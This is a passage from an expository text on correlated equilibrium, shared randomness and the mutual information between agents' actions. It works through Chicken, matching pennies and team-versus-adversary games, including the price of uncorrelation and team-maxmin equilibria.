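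The factorization condition holds the state fixed, but the agents' actions are still dependent if the agents share an error. Suppose two robot cars read a road sign through the same roadside camera, which misreads it one time in ten, and both follow its reading. Given what the sign really shows, each car goes the wrong way 10% of the time, always together with the other. The mutual information between their actions is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits given the sign, and zero given the camera's reading. The formula in the antenna paper therefore requires the state to determine what every agent observes. If the observations are noisy, the errors must at least be independent for the actions to be independent given the state.

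Agents with different observations can also fail to reproduce a joint policy that has no randomness in it. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on moving many agents along paths that don't collide, distinguishes this problem from a lack of shared randomness. Let X be everything the agents observe between them, Xᵢ the part that agent i observes, and X₋ᵢ the rest. A planner who knows X has a joint policy, and the agents try to imitate it with separate policies. The average divergence of the planner's joint policy from the product of theirs is

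TC(A|X) + Σ I(Aᵢ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) + learning error

TC, the total correlation, is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint action. For two agents, it equals the mutual information between their actions. The middle term measures how much each agent's planned action depends on what only the others can observe. The learning error is zero if every agent imitates the planner as well as its own observations allow.

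For example, suppose a planner wants two drivers on the same side of the road, with each side equally likely. If the planner chooses the side by tossing a coin, the total correlation is 1 bit and no local information is missing. If the planner follows a sign that only the first driver can see, the total correlation is zero and the missing information is 1 bit. Separate policies fall short by 1 bit in both cases. To close the gap, the drivers need a shared coin in the first case, and the second driver needs to know what is on the sign in the other.

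What the agents remember also matters. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two agents each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and pull again. They earn 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. In one good joint policy, both agents choose at random in the first round, then repeat their choice if they matched or choose at random again if they didn't.

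Given the first round, the second-round actions are independent. An observer who sees only the second round sees the levers match three times in four, which is the distribution with c = 0.5. The agents do just as well if both switch levers after a match instead of repeating. But an agent that repeats does badly with one that switches, because they never match again after matching once. Their second-round levers match one time in four, so c is −0.5 and the mutual information is again 0.189 bits.

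Agents can also share training. In another game that Treutlein and colleagues discuss, agents choose among ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine at random. If all nine are equally likely, the actions of two agents from the same training run share log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information across runs, although within a given run both actions are fixed and therefore independent. The actions of two agents from different runs share no information and match one time in nine. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one these agents could both identify without having trained together.

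A shared random seed can make policies compatible, as shared training can. In the two-round game, Treutlein and colleagues had each side train up to 32 policies and keep the one that a randomly initialised neural network scored highest. Both sides used the same fixed seed for the scoring network, and the policies they kept appeared to be compatible. The researchers found this unsatisfactory because it allows an arbitrary agreement made in advance. They proposed that designers who want to test independently trained agents should share general ideas about the learning method but no seeds, parameters or code.

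Agents' actions may be dependent even when the agents share no signal or training run. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents whose actions are dependent because their decision procedures are similar. Its joint distributions describe beliefs about what the agents will do, rather than a record of what they did. If Even believes that Odd reasons exactly as Even does, Even's choice of heads is evidence that Odd will choose heads too.

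### What a record can show about communication

An analyst first has to rule out chance. Two players who toss separate fair coins have about a 2% chance of matching at least 15 times in 20 rounds, so someone who checks fifty independent pairs should expect about one to match that often.

If the dependence between two players' actions is too strong to be chance, something links the actions. The link might be a message, but it could also be a hidden cause that affects both players, since a list of instructions handed out beforehand could produce any joint distribution of actions. Correlation in the actions alone therefore never proves that the players communicated.

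An analyst can test particular explanations by conditioning on them, but some can be dismissed in advance. *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (2015) uses a lemma that implies the following: if a variable Z is independent of Even's action, then conditioning on Z can't lower the mutual information between Even's action and Odd's. The proof splits what Odd's action and Z jointly reveal about Even's action in two ways:

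I(A₁;A₂) + I(A₁;Z|A₂) = I(A₁;Z) + I(A₁;A₂|Z)

If the weather Z is independent of A₁, then I(A₁;Z) is zero, and because I(A₁;Z|A₂) can't be negative, I(A₁;A₂|Z) must be at least as large as I(A₁;A₂). The same holds with the players swapped. So the weather can explain a correlation between the players' actions only if it is related to both actions.

A lack of correlation doesn't prove that the players never communicated, either. Two drivers who agree by telephone always to keep left have zero mutual information because their actions never vary. Players can also hide their coordination while varying their actions. For example, they could secretly mark a random half of the rounds on a list, then toss a shared coin in every round. Both play what the coin shows, except that in marked rounds one of them plays the opposite. Their actions match in half the rounds and every combination is equally common,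 so the mutual information over all rounds is zero. Someone with the list could analyze the marked and unmarked rounds separately and would find 1 bit of mutual information per round in each group.

Experiments provide better evidence than records. If an experimenter tosses a coin in private and has Even play the result, no earlier agreement or shared habit can have influenced the toss. Provided the record includes every round, any dependence between the two players' moves beyond chance means that information about the coin reached Odd, perhaps through a message or because Odd saw the coin.

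Another kind of experiment interferes with the messages. In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) simulated two agents that had to get past each other through one of two narrow corridors. At each step, the agents told each other their positions and then chose their moves independently given both positions. Their whole paths could still be strongly dependent, because each move affected the positions that both agents responded to next.

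Chen and colleagues first computed policies that ignored this dependence, and the agents succeeded 99% of the time. When the agents added random errors to the positions they reported, to protect their privacy, the success rate fell to 13%. Policies designed to keep the paths' total correlation low still succeeded 92% of the time with the same kind of errors. Both pairs of agents sent a message at every step, so counting messages would not have shown which pair relied on them. In a second simulation, with four servers that needed repairs, the ordinary policies took 30 to 40 steps when communication was accurate, because each server waited for the others to reach particular states. The low-correlation policies took 3 to 6 steps but had a slightly higher risk of failure.

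## Correlated play when goals differ

A hidden list of instructions can produce any joint distribution of actions, but only if the players follow it. Players with their own goals may have reasons not to. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced what game theorists now call correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution that no player has a reason to abandon.

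The usual way to explain it uses a mediator. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution p that both players know, then privately tells each player their own action and nothing else. The players are free to ignore this advice. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by departing from a recommendation while the other player obeys. For the first player, this means that

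Σ_k p(j,k) · [u₁(j,k) − u₁(q,k)] ≥ 0

for every recommended action j and every alternative q. The sum runs over the other player's actions k, and u₁ is the first player's payoff. A player who hears j learns something about what the other player heard, and the weights p(j,k) take this into account. The second player has matching inequalities.

If p is a product distribution, a recommendation gives a player no information about the other player, and the inequalities reduce to the conditions for a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Because the inequalities are linear in p, the average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, but averaging two Nash equilibria usually makes the players' actions dependent, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium.

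### Why matching pennies forces independence

In matching pennies, each player can hear two recommendations and has one alternative to each, so there are four inequalities. With Even's action written first, they are:

- Even hears heads and obeys: p(HH) ≥ p(HT)
- Odd hears tails and obeys: p(HT) ≥ p(TT)
- Even hears tails and obeys: p(TT) ≥ p(TH)
- Odd hears heads and obeys: p(TH) ≥ p(HH)

Together they form a chain that returns to its starting point:

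p(HH) ≥ p(HT) ≥ p(TT) ≥ p(TH) ≥ p(HH)

All four probabilities must therefore equal 1/4. The earlier equilibrium argument assumed that Even and Odd choose independently. Here the mediator may use any joint distribution, but the only one that both players will obey is that of two independent fair coin flips.

For example, suppose a mediator favours Even slightly by making the coins match 55% of the time, which requires less than a hundredth of a bit of mutual information. When Odd hears heads, Odd knows that Even has probably heard heads too, and so plays tails.

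The game doesn't have to be exactly zero-sum for this to work. If Even wins 5 instead of 1 for matching on heads, the same steps give

3p(HH) ≥ p(HT) ≥ p(TT) ≥ 3p(TH) ≥ 3p(HH)

so HH and TH each have probability 1/8, and HT and TT each have 3/8. This is the Nash equilibrium of that game, and again the actions are independent.

Requiring players to act independently can leave both worse off. *Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) gives a game in which Odd gets 1 when the coins differ, Even gets 1 for matching on heads and 2 for matching on tails, and the loser gets nothing. Its only correlated equilibrium pays Odd 0.5 and Even 0.667. A joint distribution that makes their choices slightly dependent would pay them 0.533 and 0.7, but Even would rather play tails when told to play heads. Odd would still get 0.533 if Even switched, and Seven proposes judging joint distributions by the payoffs they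 guarantee despite such deviations, rather than by whether players would always follow their instructions.

The chain also assumes that one player's switch does not change the other's action. This is true when players follow a mediator's recommendations, but not when one spies on the other. If Even glimpses Odd's coin and matches it three times in four, Odd gains nothing by turning the coin over, because Even would glimpse the new side. A mediator's recommendations could produce the same pattern of play, but Odd would stop following them, because Even would not react to the switch. Opposed goals therefore undermine dependence between the players' actions when it comes from a shared signal, but not when it comes from one player watching the other.

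### Chicken and the battle of the sexes

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a version in which both drivers get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would like the other to swerve.

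Suppose a mediator puts probability 1/3 on each of the three outcomes without a crash. A driver who hears "stay" knows that the other has heard "swerve", and gets 7 by staying or 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Swerving gives an average payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while staying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

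The review *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) gives a formula for the symmetric correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In this game, that equilibrium puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each outcome in which only one driver swerves.

| How the drivers choose | Both swerve | One swerves | Neither swerves | Average payoff to each | Mutual information in bits |
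|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (mixed Nash equilibrium) | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 | 0 |
| A public coin decides who swerves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Aumann's mediator | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| The mediator with the highest total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 | 0.12 |

The number of bits used to coordinate is a poor guide to the resulting payoff. The public coin uses the most bits but gives the lowest payoff. The best mediator uses half as many bits as Aumann's and gives a higher payoff, although a driver told to swerve is exactly indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

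The mediators in the last two rows have to keep their recommendations private. If the drivers knew that both had been told to swerve, each would stay. A driver told to swerve does so only because the other may have been told to stay. Privacy lets the drivers reach an outcome that neither would accept if they knew it was coming, which no public signal can do. With public signals alone, the drivers can only take turns between Nash equilibria, whose payoffs add up to at most 9.33, compared with 10 under Aumann's mediator.

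In the battle of the sexes, a public signal is enough to coordinate the players. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and 0 each if they go to different events. If they choose independently in the mixed equilibrium, each gets 2/3 on average. If they pick the event by a coin toss they both see, each gets 1.5 on average, and neither wants to switch after seeing the result. Their actions then have 1 bit of mutual information.

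### What correlation can earn in a zero-sum game

In every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the first player's expected payoff is exactly the value of the game, v. Either player can ignore the mediator and use a safe policy. The first player's safe policy guarantees v on average, so obeying the mediator must give at least v. By the same reasoning, obeying gives the second player at least −v. The payoffs add up to zero, so they must be v and −v. Seven proves this differently, using the guarantees.

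Each player's marginal probabilities must also form an optimal policy, one that guarantees the player's share of the value. If the second player's did not, the first player could earn more than v by always playing some fixed action instead of following the mediator's recommendations. Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* shows that the two marginals together form a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, in zero-sum games and in a somewhat wider class.

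That doesn't quite mean the actions are independent. A correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game need not even be a mixture of pairs of optimal policies, although Aumann wrote in a footnote that it always is. Suppose the coins in matching pennies come in red and blue, and colour has no effect on the payoffs. A mediator picks the sides with two independent fair tosses, then picks the first coin's colour with a third. The second coin gets the same colour unless both coins show tails, in which case it gets the other colour. A player who knows their own side and colour still thinks the other player is equally likely to show heads or tails, so neither can gain by disobeying the mediator.

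The mediator satisfies the rule every time, but no mixture of pairs of optimal policies can. Under such a mixture, all four combinations of sides are equally common, and a fixed choice of colours for each side can satisfy the rule in at most three of them. If Even's heads has the same colour as both of Odd's sides, and Even's tails has the same colour as Odd's heads, then Even's tails also has the same colour as Odd's tails, but the rule requires those two to differ. The players' actions under the mediator share 1 bit of information, but this information doesn't help either player win.

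According to Viossat, Forges (1990), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, noted that a two-player zero-sum game has a unique correlated equilibrium exactly when it has a unique Nash equilibrium, and that almost all such games do. In almost all of them, then, the only joint distribution that both players will follow is a product distribution. This result is limited to two players. When two teammates play against a third player, they can gain from sharing a secret signal.

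### Rock-paper-scissors and the weaker condition

Moulin and Vial proposed a less demanding test in 1978, later named "coarse correlated equilibrium". Each player decides whether to accept the mediator's advice before hearing it. A player who accepts must follow the advice, and a player who refuses picks one fixed action. The joint distribution passes if neither player would gain by refusing while the other accepts. According to Seven, this concept differs from correlated equilibrium in when a player can deviate.

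When each player has two actions, the two tests are equivalent. A player who commits to heads acts differently only when the advice would have been tails, so the gain from committing equals the gain from disobeying "tails". The chain of reasoning for matching pennies therefore also holds under the weaker test.

With three actions, the tests can give different results. Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors picks an action at random and tells both players to play it, so that they always tie and each earns zero. A player who ignores the advice and, for example, always plays paper also earns zero, because the opponent still plays each action a third of the time. Always tying is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players have exactly opposed goals, but each player's action completely determines the other's, with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of mutual information between them.

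In rock-paper-scissors, advising both players to make the same move is not a correlated equilibrium. A player told to play rock knows that the other was told the same, and so plays paper instead. Viossat shows that the game has only one correlated equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and play each move with equal probability. Whether opposed goals force independence in this game therefore depends on whether the players can still change their minds after hearing the advice.

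The tying players' marginals are still optimal, because the argument about fixed actions does not depend on what is recommended. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof that also covers approximate equilibria. If neither player can gain more than ε by refusing the advice, neither can gain more than 2ε by changing policy when both play their marginals independently. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends this to two-player zero-sum games that move through a series of states.

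Replacing a joint distribution with the product of its marginals made the two cooperating drivers crash half the time, but in a two-player zero-sum game it turns a coarse correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium. This is useful because some learning algorithms reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium. The regret-based procedure in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter.

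When the goals are only partly opposed, being bound by the advice can be worth something. Forges and Ray go through an example from Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is top and left, which gives each player 3. If a mediator picked one of the three diagonal cells at random and both players followed the advice, each would get 4 on average. A player who refused the advice before hearing it would average at most 2.67. But if the first player hears "bottom", playing top instead raises their payoff from 2 to 4. The players can therefore get the extra payoff only if something holds them to an advance agreement to follow the advice.

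### Do rational players need a mediator?

Aumann's 1987 paper removes the need for a mediator, which Even and Odd would be unlikely to hire. He wanted an account of equilibrium that doesn't assume that players know each other's policies. He argued that the usual justification for Nash equilibrium is close to circular, since each player should play their part because the other will.

In Aumann's model, a state of the world specifies everything that a player could be uncertain about, including what each player does. Each player knows some facts about the state, always including their own action. The players start with the same probabilities over states (the common prior assumption) and differ only in what they have since learned. A player is Bayes rational if their action maximizes their expected payoff given what they know. Aumann proved that if every player is Bayes rational in every state,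 the joint distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

The proof starts with the situations in which Even plays heads. In each of them, heads is at least as good for Even as tails, given what Even knows there. Averaging over those situations with the common prior gives the inequality for an Even who hears "heads". The same argument applies to every action of every player. The converse also holds, because a mediator's recommendations are a kind of private information.

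Players in this model don't have to toss coins, because the probabilities describe their uncertainty about each other. Aumann also does without the small private differences in payoffs that Harsanyi used in place of coins.

Aumann anticipated the objection that the model leaves players no free choice, since the state already specifies what they do. He replied that the model describes the view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose. He also addressed how Even's own choice could be evidence about Odd's. In his account, Even learns about Odd's choice from the information that led to Even's own, and the choice itself adds nothing.

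The mediator is then only a way of describing the result. Aumann's 1974 device already worked without recommendations. It picks A, B or C at random, tells one player only whether A came up, and tells the other only whether C did. In Chicken, the first driver can stay if A comes up and the second can stay if C does, with each swerving otherwise. This produces the same distribution as the mediator who gives each driver an expected payoff of 5. Forges and Ray call a mediator "metaphoric" when it stands in for whatever information the players may have. In one of Aumann's examples, that information is what two players learned at the same business school.

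This answers the objection that real opponents have no mediator, but it doesn't show where two particular players would get their correlation from. In Chicken, two strangers with no shared history can't get 5 each just by being rational. They need something like the device with A, B and C, and the theorem only establishes which distributions are possible once they have it.

There is also some evidence that people follow a real mediator's advice when it is in their interest. Forges and Ray report that in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with a Chicken game, people followed about 75% of recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% from devices that weren't. They caution that it is hard to tell why people obeyed. The definition of correlated equilibrium assumes full obedience, but 75% might be enough, because with Aumann's payoffs and his mediator, obeying remains the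 best response as long as the other driver obeys at least two-thirds of the time.

### The dispute over the common prior

The assumption that players share a prior is harder to defend. Suppose Even believes the coins will match with probability 2/3 and Odd believes they will differ with probability 2/3, whatever side either of them plays. Both are following their best policies given their beliefs. Each expects to win 1/3 per round, but in a zero-sum game their expected winnings must sum to zero, so at least one of them must be wrong.

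Aumann gives a more extreme example. In a three-by-three zero-sum game, each player has one clearly sensible action, and if both take it, the first player wins 1. The other actions amount to matching pennies for a stake of 9. If both players are confident enough of winning, each will pass over the sensible action and expect to win 3. Aumann calls this a subjective correlated equilibrium. Without a common prior, his theorem gives only this weaker concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* also explains.

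He defends the common prior assumption on several grounds. Economists, he says, make it almost everywhere, usually without noticing. He also argues that probabilities differ from tastes, since it makes sense to ask an expert for an unbiased estimate of a probability but not for advice on what to like. People who have always had the same information therefore have no rational basis for disagreeing. Finally, without the assumption, hardly any predictions are left. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better), both players can expect nearly their highest possible payoff in a subjective correlated equilibrium.

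The last point shows how much depends on the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. The argument about shared information is better, but real opponents have rarely had the same information all their lives, and a prior is supposed to describe what they believed before they had any information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and points out that Aumann's claim depends on it. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality.

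After a hundred rounds of matching pennies in which the coins matched half the time, neither Even nor Odd has much reason to keep expecting a profit. Strangers playing a single round have no such experience to learn from. For them, Aumann's theorem rules out correlated actions only if they are both rational and any disagreement between them comes entirely from having seen different things.

### Picking one equilibrium among many

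Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, but Chicken has infinitely many, so predicting what the drivers will do requires a reason to prefer one. Earlier researchers picked the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the one best for the worst-off player, or the one best for a particular player. Each of these rules assumes that the predictor knows what the players are jointly aiming for.

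In *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) choose the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, building on earlier work that did the same for single-round games. There is always exactly one such equilibrium. If two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, their average would also be an equilibrium and would have higher entropy than either.

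The rule is cautious. Log-loss is −log₂ of the probability a prediction gave to what actually happened, so it is infinite when something happens that the prediction had ruled out. If the players are following some correlated equilibrium and the predictor doesn't know which, predicting the maximum-entropy one gives the smallest worst-case expected log-loss.

In the version of Chicken that Ziebart and colleagues use, both drivers get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash because neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The maximum entropy rule assigns probability 1/4 to every outcome, so its log loss is 2 bits whatever the drivers do. Of the four equilibria they compare, it is the only one that allows for a crash. The drivers' choices are independent under this distribution, and each driver's expected payoff is 2, compared with 2.67 if a mediator assigns probability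 1/3 to each outcome without a crash.

However, maximizing entropy doesn't always make actions independent. Independent actions have the highest entropy for given marginals, but maximizing entropy can also change the marginals. With Aumann's payoffs, equal probabilities are not an equilibrium, because a driver told to stay would rather swerve. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, both drivers swerve 25.8% of the time, exactly one swerves 59.3% of the time, and neither swerves 14.8% of the time. The mutual information between their actions is about 0.03 bits, and each driver gets 4.22, which is less than in the independent mixed equilibrium. A predictor who hedges this way isn't claiming that the drivers would want to play like this.

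Ziebart and colleagues' own contribution is to extend the rule to Markov games, in which the players' actions affect which state comes next. They maximise the causal entropy:

Σ_t H(A_t | A₁, …, A_{t−1}, S₁, …, S_t)

A_t is the joint action at step t, and S_t is the state. Each term is the uncertainty about the next joint action given the states and actions so far. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states, which a predictor can't yet have seen. For example, a predictor that saw a wreck in the next state could easily tell that neither driver swerved.

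Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, it finds the joint distribution that maximises the entropy of the current actions plus the expected entropy of later ones, subject to the condition that no player gains by disobeying. It imposes this condition even in states the players would never reach. In the resulting equilibrium, no player can make their own actions less predictable without giving up some payoff. The log-loss guarantee applies only to players in a correlated equilibrium, so it would not cover the rock-paper-scissors players who always tie.

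## A team against an adversary: what independent choice costs

In a two-player zero-sum game, a shared signal can't earn either player more than the value of the game, but it can do more for a team. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses a version of matching pennies in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the opponent if all three pennies match, and otherwise nobody wins.

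The teammates have to match each other while staying unpredictable to their opponent. If they agreed to always play heads, they would match, but an opponent who found out would play tails every time, and the team would never win. It is hard to be unpredictable and still match when each teammate has a separate coin, because their flips may differ.

### A quarter or a half

Suppose the teammates play heads with probabilities x and y, independently of each other. The team wins with probability xy if the opponent plays heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the opponent plays tails. An opponent who knows x and y picks whichever is smaller. Multiplied together, the two probabilities give

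x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

Neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) can exceed 1/4, so their product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4. If both teammates toss fair coins, both probabilities equal 1/4. This is the team-maxmin value of the game, the most that teammates who choose independently can guarantee.

If the teammates can both see a fair coin that the opponent can't, and both play what it shows, they win half the time whatever the opponent does. No joint distribution guarantees more, because the probabilities of "both heads" and "both tails" add up to at most 1, and the opponent can always play the side the teammates are less likely to agree on. Each teammate still plays heads half the time, so the increase from 1/4 to 1/2 comes entirely from the dependence between their choices.

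Without the shared coin, the minimax theorem fails for the team. If the opponent commits first and plays heads with probability z, teammates who know z can both play heads when z is above 1/2 and both play tails otherwise. They then win with probability z or 1 − z, whichever is larger. The opponent does best by tossing a fair coin, which limits the team to 1/2. The team therefore gets 1/4 if it commits first and 1/2 if the opponent does.

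In a two-player game, committing first is harmless because a player can mix two replies in any proportion. But separate teammates can't play a half-and-half mixture of "both heads" and "both tails" without a shared signal, because it is not a product distribution. With a shared signal, they get 1/2 whichever side commits first.

### What partial coordination buys

The teammates can also coordinate imperfectly. Suppose HH and TT each have probability v, and HT and TH each have probability 1/2 − v, where the letters now stand for the two teammates' pennies. The team wins with probability v against either of the opponent's actions. The teammates match each other with probability 2v, so the mutual information between their actions is

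I(A₁;A₂) = 1 − h(2v)

| Guaranteed payoff v | Probability that the teammates match | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.189 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

No other joint distribution guarantees v with less mutual information. Raising the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.3 takes 0.029 bits, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.5 takes 0.469 bits. A team with a weak or unreliable link can therefore get much of the benefit.

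### Why the signal has to be secret

If the opponent can also see the shared coin, teammates who follow it never win, because the opponent plays the opposite side. They would do better to each toss their own coin instead. If the opponent sees the shared coin correctly with probability r, teammates who always follow it win with probability 1 − r. At r = 3/4, this is no better than choosing independently.

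Over a long game, the team could do better by hashing blocks of tosses, as Alice did to hide her moves from Bob. At r = 3/4, the 0.811 bits per toss that stay hidden are enough for a secret shared coin in about 81% of the rounds. If the team used independent coins in the other rounds, it would win about 0.45 per round.

The teammates don't have to be in contact when they draw the signal. Farina suggests that they could feed the time from a shared clock into a random number generator. The opponent can presumably read a clock too, so the teammates would have to keep something else secret, such as the program or a number they add to the time.

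### Plans, signals and conversation

Farina describes a team without a shared signal as one whose members never communicate, while Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, lets them talk before the game but not during it. The payoff depends on whether they share a random draw that the opponent doesn't know. Teammates who meet and agree that each will toss a coin later are guaranteed 1/4. If they instead toss one coin at the meeting and both remember the result, they have a shared signal and are guaranteed 1/2.

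For games with several moves, Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish two devices that a team might use. A correlation device draws a joint plan before the game and gives each teammate their part of it. A communication device keeps working during the game, taking teammates' reports of what they have seen and recommending their next moves. Teammates have no reason to lie in these reports because they all want the same result.

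Farina compares the correlation device to a stack of envelopes. The teammates write a complete plan for both of them in each envelope, then pick one at random just before the game. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) gives two real examples, colluding poker players and the two defenders in bridge, whom the rules forbid to communicate privately once play begins. They can still see each other's moves, but so can the opponent.

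Talking during play doesn't help in the three-player pennies game, because nobody has seen anything worth reporting. Celli and Gatti construct a game where it does help by adding a spy to the team. With pennies, the opponent turns a coin first, and the spy, who has no penny, sees it. The two other teammates then turn theirs. If the spy can talk to them, they match the opponent every time and the team gets 1. If the team has only a correlation device, the spy can't help and the team gets 1/2. If the teammates choose independently, the team gets 1/4.

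The shared coin makes the teammates' actions depend on each other but leaves them independent of the opponent's. The spy's report, which takes one bit, makes them depend on the opponent's action as well. The teammates can't replace that bit by preparing in advance, because the opponent hasn't chosen yet.

### The team-maxmin equilibrium

The question of whether a team that chooses independently would stay with its safest plan goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). According to Iimura, von Stengel and Koller proved that any plan that achieves the team-maxmin value is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. Game theorists call such an equilibrium a team-maxmin equilibrium.

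The second half of the theorem is easy to prove. In any Nash equilibrium, the adversary minimizes the team's payoff given the team's policies. The team therefore gets the payoff those policies guarantee, which can't exceed the best guarantee.

For the first half, the adversary needs a mix against which no teammate gains by changing policy alone. Iimura's proof, which also covers many games with infinitely many actions, starts by supposing that no such mix exists. By the minimax theorem, each teammate would then have an alternative policy such that, whatever the adversary does, the team's payoff is higher than its current guarantee when averaged over the cases in which one teammate switches and the others stay put.

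If all the teammates move a small fraction ε of the way towards their alternatives at once, the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects, each multiplied by ε, plus terms of order ε² for the cases in which two or more teammates switch together. When ε is small enough, those terms don't matter and the team's guarantee rises, which is a contradiction because the team already had the best guarantee.

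In the team-maxmin equilibrium of the pennies game, all three players toss fair coins. If only one teammate switches to heads, the team still wins 1/4. If both switched to heads, they would win 1/2, but Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone. Iimura shows that a restricted minimax theorem holds if at most one teammate may depart from the plan.

The game also has equilibria that are much worse for the team. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) points out that if both teammates always play tails and the opponent always plays heads, the team gets nothing. Neither teammate can improve on this alone, because switching to heads would leave the two teammates mismatched. Planning together can therefore raise the team's payoff from 0 to 1/4 even without a shared signal, and adding the signal raises it to 1/2.

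### How much a team can lose

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's best guarantee with a shared signal divided by its best guarantee without one. This ratio is 2 in the pennies game. For k teammates with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the ratio is at most m^(k−1) and that some games reach this limit.

The worst case is a larger version of the same game, in which all k teammates must match the opponent's choice among m sides to win. The team wins with probability 1/m if the teammates share a signal, but 1/m^k if they choose independently. With two teammates and ten sides, the chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. With three teammates and two sides, as with pennies, they are 1 in 2 and 1 in 8.

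To show that no game is worse, Basilico and colleagues turn any joint distribution into separate policies. One teammate keeps their marginal probabilities. Each of the others chooses with equal probability among the actions they sometimes take under the joint distribution. Any joint action that had probability p then has probability at least p/m^(k−1), so the team keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of its guarantee.

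Simply keeping everyone's marginals can do much worse. Suppose the team wins 1 if all three pennies match on heads and 9 if they match on tails:

| The teammates' policies | Expected payoff if the opponent plays heads | Expected payoff if the opponent plays tails | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal: both heads 90% of the time, otherwise both tails | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Separate coins, each heads 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
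| The recipe: one coin 90% heads, the other fair | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Best separate coins, each heads 75% of the time | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The separate 90% coins are the product distribution nearest to the shared signal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they lose nine-tenths of the guarantee. The recipe loses half, which is the limit for two teammates with two actions.

These are worst cases. Basilico and colleagues also generated 100 games with random payoffs for each size they tried. With two teammates, the average price of uncorrelation settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. Celli and Gatti found a similar gap between the worst case and the average in games with several moves. In a three-player game with 2,048 possible endings, a communication device can be worth more than 45 times as much as a correlation device, but the average ratio in their random games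 was below 2.

A likely reason is that teams in random games don't need to randomise over many actions. Basilico and colleagues note that m in their limit can be replaced by the number of actions the team's plan uses. A team with one joint action that works well whatever the adversary does loses nothing by choosing independently. The averages from random games are therefore a poor guide for a team whose members must match each other's actions while hiding them from the adversary. The standard test games included one exception, a model of sellers who compete on price, in which correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

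### Finding the best plan

One might expect a team with fewer ways to coordinate to have an easier problem to solve, but the opposite is true:

| What the teammates share | Payoff in the spy game | Finding the best plan in games with several moves |
|---|---|---|
| A plan only | 1/4 | NP-hard, even with one move each |
| A plan and a secret random signal | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Private conversation during play | 1 | Polynomial time |

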